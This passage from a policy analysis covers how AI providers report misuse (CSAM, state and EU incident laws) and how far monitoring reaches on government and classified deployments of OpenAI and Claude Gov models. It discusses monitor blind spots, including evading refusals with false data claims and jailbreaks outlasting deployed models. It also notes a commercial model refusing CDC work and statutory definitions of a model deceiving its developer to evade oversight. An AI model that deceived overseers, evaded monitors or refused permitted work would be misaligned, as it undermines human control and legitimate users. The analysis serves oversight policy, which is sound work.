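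On the victims' side, Edelson PC asks whether OpenAI's policy considered the risk of staying silent or only the risk of reporting too much. A false referral mainly harms the user and their family, but a failure to report can harm people like those Van Rootselaar shot, who had no part in the conversation and no chance to protect themselves. A ban without a referral can even leave potential victims worse off, because the provider can no longer monitor a user it already considers dangerous.

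It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented this attack. TechCrunch reports that the local police already knew Van Rootselaar because they had been called to her home after she started a fire while on drugs. She had also posted about guns on Reddit and apparently made a game simulating a mall shooting on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Had OpenAI reported her, the police might have treated the report as one more worrying sign, or it might have led them to connect the others.

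Fiction is the most difficult problem for any reporting threshold. A dangerous user can present a plan as a story, as ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to do, so reviewers can't safely dismiss violent stories. But if they treat stories as threats, they will refer novelists and teenagers who like horror. Details from real life, such as a map of the user's own school, are a better sign of a real plan than violence is, but careful users will leave them out once they know reviewers look for them.

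## Reports to child-protection bodies, regulators and other providers

US providers can generally choose whether to tell the police about a threat of violence, but they must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once they know about it. Newer laws in California, New York and the European Union also require AI developers to report certain incidents, though few ordinary misuse cases are serious enough to count. Providers also warn one another about misuse, though they have no legal duty to.

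### The duty to report child sexual abuse

Providers report CSAM to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report as soon as reasonably possible once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an offence. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to child sex trafficking and to enticement, which means trying to persuade a child to take part in sexual activity. Reporting a CSAM offence that is only planned is optional.

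The law does not require providers to monitor their users or search for the material, and a provider that does not search will rarely have anything to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both search voluntarily.

A report can include the user's apparent identity and location, when and how the user sent the material, the images themselves and the whole communication that contained them. But the provider decides which of these to include, so it can meet its legal duty with a report that has almost no information the police can use.

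After reporting, the provider must keep the contents of the report for a year, along with any other readily accessible data that might explain them. The period was 90 days until 2024, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The statute contains no exception for zero data retention, so reporting a single image can create a year-long record for an account whose data the provider otherwise doesn't store.

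A provider can be fined only if it knowingly and wilfully fails to report. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine is $850,000 for the first failure and $1 million for each later one. These are small sums for the largest AI companies, which probably have more to fear from the publicity.

### What the counts measure

The AI companies' latest figures use different units:

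| Company | Period | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 | Reports |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | Reports |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports |
| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | Over 1.1 million | Reports about training data |

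None of these figures is a count of offenders. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that its total includes follow-up reports on the worst cases.

In NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 1.5 million of the year's 21.3 million reports had some link to generative AI. Most of those came from Amazon and concerned suspected CSAM it had found in data for training models, not misuse by users. Amazon's reports contained no information about offenders or victims that the police could act on. Of the 400,000 or so AI-linked reports from other sources, more than 182,000 involved people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it.

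Even the smaller total is hard to interpret. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that the "Generative AI" box on the CyberTipline form means different things at different companies.

About 84 per cent of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026 came from hash matching against known images. Another 13 per cent came from a classifier for new material, and 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking or a child in imminent danger. Most of the reports therefore concerned known images that people uploaded, not material Claude produced.

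Some of the increase since 2025 must also come from better detection. In an earlier document covering the year to March 2025, Anthropic reported 859 images and was still looking for a suitable way to detect new CSAM. Its overall enforcement has also grown, with 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

### Why a report from an API may lead nowhere

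NCMEC needs to know where a user is to send a report to the right police force, and 77 per cent of its 2025 reports involved users outside the United States. The user's location is harder to find in API traffic, because the provider may see only the network address of the customer's server, which could be in a different country from the user. As with a threat of violence, the police may have to ask the customer who the end user is.

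More than half of the 2025 reports from Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence had happened. The reasons probably differ between companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports Senator Chuck Grassley's complaint that Amazon deliberately designed its systems not to collect user information. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.

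It also matters who runs the model. Anthropic matches hashes on the services it operates itself, while its partners do their own screening.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a frontier developer to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a cloud company that only resells such models has no duty to report. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

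- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

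Customer misuse would normally have to fall under the second item, and the threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. A single incident would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, with "no meaningful human oversight", carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

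New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses almost the same definitions (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). Summaries of the version passed in 2025 are out of date because the state has since repealed and replaced that text.

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers in New York 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened, or know enough to reasonably believe so. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

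The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it is not a general duty to warn. A user who describes plans for a shooting would not trigger it. Even the Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people and injured 27, falls below the threshold of 50.

### Would a fraud ring or an intrusion count?

The Cambodian scam network described earlier would not have qualified in either state, because the losses mentioned in the scammers' conversations were far below $1 billion and people, rather than a model, ran the scams.

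The GTG-1002 espionage campaign comes closer, since Claude did most of the tactical work. But people chose the targets and approved the main steps, which looks like meaningful oversight, and no published evidence shows damage near $1 billion. The theft of Mexican government data would also fail the damage test, unless someone could put a very high price on the data.

A more autonomous attack could be harder to classify. Suppose an unsupervised model broke into a hospital network and could have killed hundreds of patients, but staff restored the systems after two people had died. A developer might argue that no catastrophe had happened. A regulator might reply that the wording requires only that a catastrophic risk materialised and caused some harm. Neither law settles whether the actual harm must reach the threshold.

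California's legislators deliberately narrowed the law. A California Assembly analysis lists a change that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". As a result, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights under this law until somebody was hurt.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

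The EU's July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for a first report. Signatories must report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required in a misuse case | Linked to a risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same | A single death or another serious harm |
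| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Fraud ring | Almost never | Almost never | Possibly, if the losses are serious enough |
| Intrusion aided by a model | Only if catastrophic and largely unsupervised | The same | Probably, if the breach is serious |

The EU entries are less certain than they look, because a developer has to decide whether its model's help "indirectly" led to the harm. A model that wrote the attacker's software clearly contributed. The answer is less clear if the model translated a friendly message for a scammer, who could have used any translation program.

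The public will learn little from the state reports, because California and New York exempt them from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for California's first summary, and New York's is due a year later. California's reporting threshold is so high that its summary could be empty even after a year of serious intrusions.

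*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the office that enforces the Act to consider additional reporting requirements. Under *Section 1427* (2026), a large developer that fails to report an incident could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### What providers tell one another

Because the new laws leave out most misuse, companies usually learn about each other's dangerous users through voluntary warnings. In the Kenyan case mentioned earlier, a warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to the account producing political posts. Without it, the users could have kept using Claude after losing their OpenAI accounts again.

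Some of these warnings go directly from one company to another. Others can go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Three kinds of information are useful for stopping misuse:

- Account indicators, such as email addresses, network addresses and payment details, can lead straight to a banned user's other accounts. But a user can replace them, and thousands of innocent people may share the network address of a VPN.
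- Techniques, such as a new jailbreak, allow another company to test its own model and retrain its classifiers. They need not reveal anything about the person who used them.
- Prompts are the most specific evidence, especially when an operation sends the same one from thousands of accounts. They may also contain private information about the user or a victim.

Child protection has a more developed system. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes of known CSAM with 78 companies. Its analysts review each image or video at least three times before adding it to the list. Companies can then use the hashes to find copies without exchanging the files. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes another channel, through which 60 member companies share practices that have worked for them.

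A hash list would work less well for other misuse, because an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds, while an abusive image often circulates unchanged for years. There is also no equivalent of NCMEC's analysts to check that a prompt is part of an attack before other companies look for it.

### What limits sharing

Privacy law makes some kinds of information easier to share than others. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, a US provider can usually give another company account records, but it needs a specific exception to disclose what the user wrote. In Europe, an email address or IP address can be personal data, so both companies need a legal basis for handling it. Providers can avoid most of these problems by sharing only the techniques used for misuse, without data about the users.

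Competition law is a concern because the companies are rivals. If they agreed to ban everyone on a shared list, a rejected customer could accuse them of a collective boycott. The legal risk is lower if each company treats a warning as a lead and decides for itself whether to ban the customer.

That practice also protects users from mistakes. Suppose a provider wrongly bans a security researcher and passes on the researcher's email address. If other companies ban the address without checking, the researcher could lose access to every frontier model because of one false flag.

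Rivalry discourages sharing even when it is legal. A company that warns others about a jailbreak admits that its safeguards failed, and it may give competitors details of how its monitors work. Companies have more reason to cooperate against model copying, because the same actors threaten several of their businesses. Banned attackers may also turn to companies outside the group, such as unauthorised resellers of access to Claude.

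### What victims hear

Victims often hear nothing from the provider. The reporting rules in California and New York require developers to inform the authorities but not the people harmed. For CSAM, the U.S. Code allows a provider to disclose the contents of its report only to law enforcement, to NCMEC or in response to legal process, so the provider cannot voluntarily send them to the child's family.

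In 2025 NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 notices about images and other content involving child victims, and companies took the images and videos down after 2.6 days on average. Young people can also use NCMEC's free Take It Down service to create a hash of an explicit picture of themselves, and participating companies use the hash to find and remove copies.

Organisations are easier to warn than individuals. An attacker's prompts often name the target organisation, and an early warning may let its security staff shut the attacker out. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic said it notified affected organisations as appropriate. If an attacker steals personal data, breach-notification laws generally make the organisation that held the data responsible for telling the people affected.

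In a romance scam, the provider may see only a first name and a few affectionate messages to translate. It can close the scammer's account, but it would need help from the messaging service to find the person about to send money.

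## What monitoring can do inside government and classified networks

A provider can close a scammer's account because it can read the traffic and control access to the model. Governments often use the same models under arrangements that remove one or both of these abilities. How much monitoring remains depends on who runs the model and who is allowed to see activity on the network.

Much government work runs on ordinary government clouds, which are data centres that a cloud company sets apart for public bodies and their contractors. Microsoft's, Azure Government, has US approval for unclassified work, including sensitive material. Microsoft also runs separate clouds for secret and top-secret work. Classified networks are usually air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or to the provider, so any monitoring has to happen inside them.

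A provider can supply a model to a classified network in two ways. It can keep running the monitors around the model, as OpenAI says it does under an agreement with the Pentagon. Or it can hand the model over for a contractor or agency to run, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, its models for national security users. The five steps of monitoring compare as follows, based on Microsoft's rules of July 2025, OpenAI's statements of February and March 2026, and a court's findings about Claude Gov in August 2026:

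| Step | Ordinary government cloud (Azure Government) | Classified cloud with the provider's safety stack (OpenAI) | Classified network where a contractor or agency runs the model (Claude Gov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | No Azure OpenAI feature stores customer data at rest; the agency can keep its own logs | Not described | The system records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read |
| Detect | Content filters run by default, but some abuse monitoring is off | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers | A limited monitor scores prompts |
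| Review | Mainly the agency's job | Cleared OpenAI staff take part, in a role OpenAI has not defined | Only the contractor or agency can do it |
| Act | Filters can block content; the agency handles other misuse | Classifiers may block requests; OpenAI can end the contract | The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot shut the model down |
| Report | Not described | Not described | Anthropic has no logs from which to make a report |

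### When the agency has to monitor itself

Microsoft does not enable all of its abuse monitoring on Azure Government, and it does not specify which features are missing. It makes the agency responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and limit misuse, and lets agencies apply for changes to the content filters. Microsoft employees may read flagged prompts on the commercial cloud, but they probably have no stored prompts to read on the government cloud.

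An agency that does its own monitoring has the advantage of knowing its users. Unlike the travel company's provider, it can match each request to a person and a job. A tax official's request to summarise a neighbour's file looks like routine work, and only the employer can check whether anyone assigned the official that file. But an agency sees only its own traffic, so it may not recognise a jailbreak that the provider has already seen elsewhere.

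Some agencies would have to do this for millions of people. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million civilian and military users. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security testing. If 1 in 100,000 users were malicious, as in the earlier example of weak flags, a platform of that size would have 30 malicious users, and security tests of the product before launch would not identify them.

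The models have also become more capable since Microsoft wrote its rules in July 2025, when Azure Government offered GPT-4o and o3-mini. Microsoft's *Azure Government* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber abilities led OpenAI to add safeguards on its own service. An agency that set up monitoring for the older models should check whether that monitoring is still adequate.

### OpenAI's safety stack on a classified cloud

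OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, on 27 February 2026. Until then it had served only unclassified government work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a model that runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer on board a drone. OpenAI runs the safety stack around the model, including classifiers that it can update. Its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and its safety and alignment researchers, who also have clearances, are "in the loop".

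This design could preserve much of the commercial process. If someone found a new jailbreak on the public service, OpenAI could retrain a classifier and deploy it in the classified cloud without replacing the model. A cleared researcher could read a flagged exchange that OpenAI's ordinary reviewers are not allowed to see.

OpenAI says the design will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Whether it can do so depends on several things that OpenAI's statement leaves open:

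- Who sees a flag. It could go to OpenAI's researchers, to a Pentagon office or to both.
- Whether a flag may leave the network, even as a bare count with no text attached.
- What the cleared staff may do about a flag. They might be able to stop a request or suspend a user, or they might only be able to give advice.
- Whether the system stores prompts, and for how long. Without stored prompts, researchers could not look back over a pattern of use.

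The rule on what may leave the network matters most for serious cases. A cleared researcher cannot tell uncleared colleagues about classified work. If the researcher found a breach, the executives deciding how to respond might not be allowed to hear the details. The only remedy OpenAI names for a breach is ending the contract, which executives would find hard to justify without knowing what had happened.

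*Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying that the contract's vague language protects leaders from having to lie to employees if the Pentagon uses the model lawfully without the leaders' knowledge. Her comment assumes that leaders could be unaware of such use despite the cleared staff.

Some of the design was also unfinished when OpenAI expressed confidence that its safety stack would prevent forbidden uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* relays a Financial Times report from early March. In that report, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". OpenAI and the Pentagon had set aside three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms.

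Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argues that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. Glover reports her saying that the contract gives OpenAI control over the models and the safety stack, and the ability to improve them. A classifier can stop a request before harm occurs, while a contract usually matters only afterwards. But a technical control is reliable only if it can recognise the forbidden use, and OpenAI has not published results showing how well its classifiers do this on military work.

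Agencies may also be able to get an OpenAI model through Microsoft. Directions on Microsoft (2024), a guide updated in August 2026, lists GPT-5.2 as available in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds. An agency that buys the model from Microsoft may have different monitors from one that uses it under OpenAI's agreement, as is the case for commercial customers.

### Claude Gov and the scores Anthropic cannot read

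More is known about Claude Gov because Anthropic sued the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favour, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed technical facts. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through the platforms of companies that work with Anthropic.

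Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot read the scores or see the Pentagon's prompts. The monitor cannot stop an answer or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's usage policy for this work is only a contractual limit, because the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

The scores may still help whoever runs the system. For example, a sudden run of high scores from one login could reveal an intruder. But someone has to set a threshold and read the flags, and Lin's order does not identify anyone who does either. Anthropic also can't compare high scores with the prompts behind them, so it can't learn from scoring mistakes as it does with its commercial classifiers.

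How useful the scores are also depends on who is misusing the model. If an employee is looking up a former partner, the agency has good reason to investigate, but if senior officials have ordered a forbidden use, the people who can read the scores work for those officials. Commercial customers who review their own flags have the same weakness, but in that case the provider runs the model and can cut off access.

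Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude Gov model once the Pentagon has deployed it, as the company told a federal appeals court in April 2026 (WJXT, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). Axios reports that Anthropic denied having any kind of "kill switch". If Anthropic ended the contract, it could refuse to supply new models, but the copy already on the network would keep working until someone there removed it.

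A deployed model also does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement to change its behaviour. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the replacement before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests.

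The tests help protect the Pentagon against a faulty or sabotaged model, but they don't prevent misuse by the Pentagon because they examine how the model behaves before deployment, not what people later ask it to do. Because models are replaced slowly, a jailbreak discovered after approval could also keep working for months, whereas a provider can update a commercial classifier much sooner.

Without logs, Anthropic has to learn about military use from conversations and news reports. In one case, an Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led its negotiations with Anthropic, took the comment as questioning whether the use was proper. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about legality, ethics or Claude's ability to do the task. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use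 and later told the Pentagon it had no objection, but Michael still cited the comment as a reason to treat the company as a risk. A provider that depends on such conversations may therefore hesitate to ask about later uses.

Most of the technical description comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it had no control, since the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disable Claude during a military operation. The Pentagon knew its own systems and had a strong reason to contradict the declaration, but it offered no evidence against it. Michael claimed in a declaration of 17 March that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off, but dropped the claim a week later. The government then focused on the risk that Anthropic would supply a sabotaged update.

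### Why government versions have fewer safeguards

Government agencies often have lawful reasons to do work that a commercial monitor would flag. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently.

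The court record does not describe the refused prompts, but commercial safeguards restrict some questions about dangerous diseases, and a public-health agency exists partly to answer such questions. Suppose that 1,000 scientists each ask 20 questions a day about dangerous viruses, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of the questions. It would raise 18,000 flags a day even if nobody at the agency intended any harm. However well the classifier recognised the subject, its flags would not help to distinguish misuse from ordinary work.

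Military and intelligence work has the same problem. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A commercial monitor would flag much of this as an attack or spying. Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, so a suitable monitor would have to detect those two uses while ignoring most other attacks and surveillance.

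Customers may also want the model itself to refuse less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents, obtained by The Intercept through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, which show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". An analyst who gets a refusal during an operation may have no time to reword the request or appeal to the provider.

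Mulligan described the Pentagon's position differently, saying that in the classified agreement it was not asking OpenAI to change how its models behave and was willing to let them refuse whatever OpenAI chose. The documents may concern another contract, and a request does not show what OpenAI delivered. OpenAI has said it is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

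Refusals matter especially when a contractor or agency runs the model. A contractor can leave out a separate classifier, but refusal training is built into the model's weights. On a network where the monitor cannot intervene, refusals may be the provider's only safeguard that can stop a request. However, the provider will not see further attempts by a refused user, and the safeguard is weaker if the provider trains the model to refuse less.

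The provider's reviewers are often missing too, because reviewers without clearance cannot read classified prompts and getting permission takes time. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting the clearance the company needed to support classified projects. Even cleared staff would need the agency to give them access to the right network and records.

OpenAI argues that other AI companies have reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. This description fits Claude Gov at least partly. Anthropic trained the model to behave safely, but its usage policy was the main protection against the two uses it refused to allow, and Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon complied.

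### What a prompt does not reveal

Even with full access to the prompts, a monitor often could not tell whether a use is lawful, because the text omits the facts that decide it. Suppose an analyst uploads 40,000 private messages and asks a model to work out which senders know each other. The analyst may have a court order covering every message or no authority at all, and the prompt could be identical in both cases. If the analyst adds that a judge has approved the search, a classifier could not verify this.

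A classifier also can't reliably tell whose messages it is processing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in an internal memo, leaked in March 2026, about OpenAI's agreement. According to The Decoder, he wrote that a model cannot tell whether the data it analyses comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether customers agreed to share the data or somebody bought it in "sketchier ways". He added that a user can sometimes get past a refusal by giving the model false information about the data.

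In a memo, Amodei estimated that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. These figures are a rival's impression, not a measurement, and Fortune (2026) reports that he later apologised over the memo. But his point about missing information does not depend on his opinion of OpenAI, and it applies equally to Claude.

A proper request can lead to a forbidden search. In his emails to the Pentagon, Amodei warned that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. For example, an analyst could ask about a foreign suspect's contacts, and the model could follow the links to hundreds of people in the United States. A classifier that checked only the prompt would miss this, because the prompt mentions only one foreigner. To detect it, a monitor would have to track the model's searches and have access to the nationality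 of the people it found.

The law is also hard to turn into a rule that a classifier can apply. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes an AI that searches every message in a large database and scores each citizen for "presumed loyalty". The blog's author believes this would currently be lawful. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, notes that recent intelligence scandals all had legal memos to justify them. A classifier cannot determine from one exchange whether a programme is lawful when lawyers can disagree after studying it in detail.

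A provider could instead set its classifier to block all bulk profiling, lawful or not. This would be easier to enforce, because the classifier would only have to detect the activity. But it would also block some legitimate intelligence work, such as searching captured messages for members of a foreign terrorist group. And if the provider limits the rule to Americans' data, the classifier again has to determine whose data it is.

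Targeting raises a different problem, because the harm depends on what somebody does with the answer. An analyst might ask a model to study satellite images and list the vehicles near a bridge that are most likely to carry missiles. The list could go into a report on enemy strength, help plan an evacuation or feed into software that assigns targets to armed drones. A monitor would receive the same images and list in each case.

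Monitoring also cannot show whether a person will check the list before anyone fires, because any check takes place later and usually in another system. An officer might spend an hour comparing each vehicle with other evidence or approve the whole list in a few seconds, and the exchange with the model would not show which.

OpenAI's rule that its models run only in the cloud addresses part of this problem. OpenAI argues that the rule prevents their use in fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device. But Glover cites an unnamed source who told The Verge that much of the identifying and tracking of targets already happens in the cloud. A model there could supply the target list even if different software controlled the weapon. The rule does even less to prevent mass surveillance, which involves so much data that it would normally take place in the cloud.

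Monitors are better at detecting scale and speed. The same request repeated for a million names looks different from a question about one suspect. If a system sends several requests a second and acts on each answer immediately, probably no person is reading the answers. Such speed was also a clue in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A stateful monitor could flag both patterns. But lawful intelligence work can also be large and automated, so somebody would still have to find out who authorised the activity and what it was for. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to do this if the Pentagon let them see records outside the model's own logs.

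An agency's software could supply some of the missing facts by labeling each request with the legal authority, the origin of the data and the name of the officer who must approve any action. The system could then reject a request that lacked a valid label or went beyond the search a court had approved. This would help catch an employee who exceeded an order, but not an agency that supplied false labels, because the provider would have nothing to compare them with.

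## Who can enforce usage limits against a government customer

A provider that can neither see nor stop a use must rely on the contract and the government's own oversight to enforce its usage policy. To object or withdraw under the contract, the provider must first learn of a breach and then confront a customer that can exclude it from other public work. Anthropic faced that power in early 2026, when it refused to drop two limits from its terms for the Pentagon.

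### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare applied even where the law allowed these uses. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". According to Judge Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two bans.

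OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's formula of "all lawful purposes", and its agreement then sets limits, most of which depend on existing rules. OpenAI describes one of its red lines as a ban on directing autonomous weapons, but the published clause is narrower. The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If no rule requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid the model from directing it, and OpenAI has to rely on its cloud-only deployment to prevent that. The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already require a person's approval.

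OpenAI says that a later change in the law would not weaken these limits, because the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed it. The published text supports this claim best for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. It cites the surveillance laws by name and elsewhere mentions only "applicable law". A government lawyer could argue that "applicable law" means the law in force when somebody uses the model. OpenAI has published only extracts, so another clause may settle the question.

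The surveillance limits in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon changed within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 26 February, the day before the agreement, Amodei (2026) had described a gap in the law that lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He added, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data.

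The new clause covers Amodei's example only if the surveillance is intentional. The analyst in the earlier example, whose question about a foreign suspect led the model to hundreds of Americans, may not have broken it. OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but the added clauses OpenAI quotes do not mention this.

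The only known source on Google's terms for classified work is a single press report. According to that report, Google must adjust its safety filters when the government asks and has no right to veto lawful operations. If the report is right, the filters would protect against an employee's misuse only as long as the government wanted them to.

| Company | Stated limits | Control over safeguards | Remedy for a breach |
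|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | No technical means of enforcing the limits | Contractual only; Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no control of weapons or high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a person | OpenAI runs and updates the safety stack | Ending the contract |
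| Google, from one press report | Contract not published | Google adjusts filters at the government's request | No veto over lawful operations |

### The Pentagon's objection to a "private veto"

The Pentagon holds that the law, and officials who answer to voters, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government in one of the court cases that followed. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

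There is also a practical worry that a limit could take effect in the middle of an operation. In a memo of 2 March, Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations, wrote that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage limits, and she described the phone call as part of an offer to allow exceptions to those limits.

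Both descriptions could be accurate. Suppose a ship's crew uses a model to coordinate its defences, and a swarm of drones approaches too fast for a person to approve each shot. A contract with no exceptions would forbid the crew to let the model fire. A contract that allowed exceptions by telephone would be less restrictive, but the captain would need the company's permission within seconds. The call would therefore relax Anthropic's rule while also giving the company a veto over the captain's decision.

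Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He gave a different reason for each limit. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital, but current models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. He considered mass surveillance wrong even if the technology worked, and said it was legal only because the law had not caught up.

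The reliability argument is easier for a supplier to make because it resembles a manufacturer's load limit on a crane. The Pentagon can answer it by testing the model and accepting the risk itself. With the surveillance argument, a supplier would be enforcing a rule that Congress has not passed. It would be reasonable for Anthropic to refuse to sell its model for surveillance and for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Amodei said this too, and he offered to help move the military to another provider.

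The Pentagon has since described the limits more broadly. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That does not match the court record, in which the talks failed over the two uses alone.

### The question about one operation

A provider that cannot see military use can ask about it afterwards, but the Pentagon treated even that as a threat. As described earlier, an Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Michael's memo lists the comment last among the things that had raised Anthropic's risk level and says it "further compounded" the company's hostile posture. It also says the contract clearly permitted the use.

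If the contract was that clear, the Pentagon could have answered the question in a sentence. But the question came through another contractor during military operations, so an officer could well have wondered whether Claude would still be available the next day.

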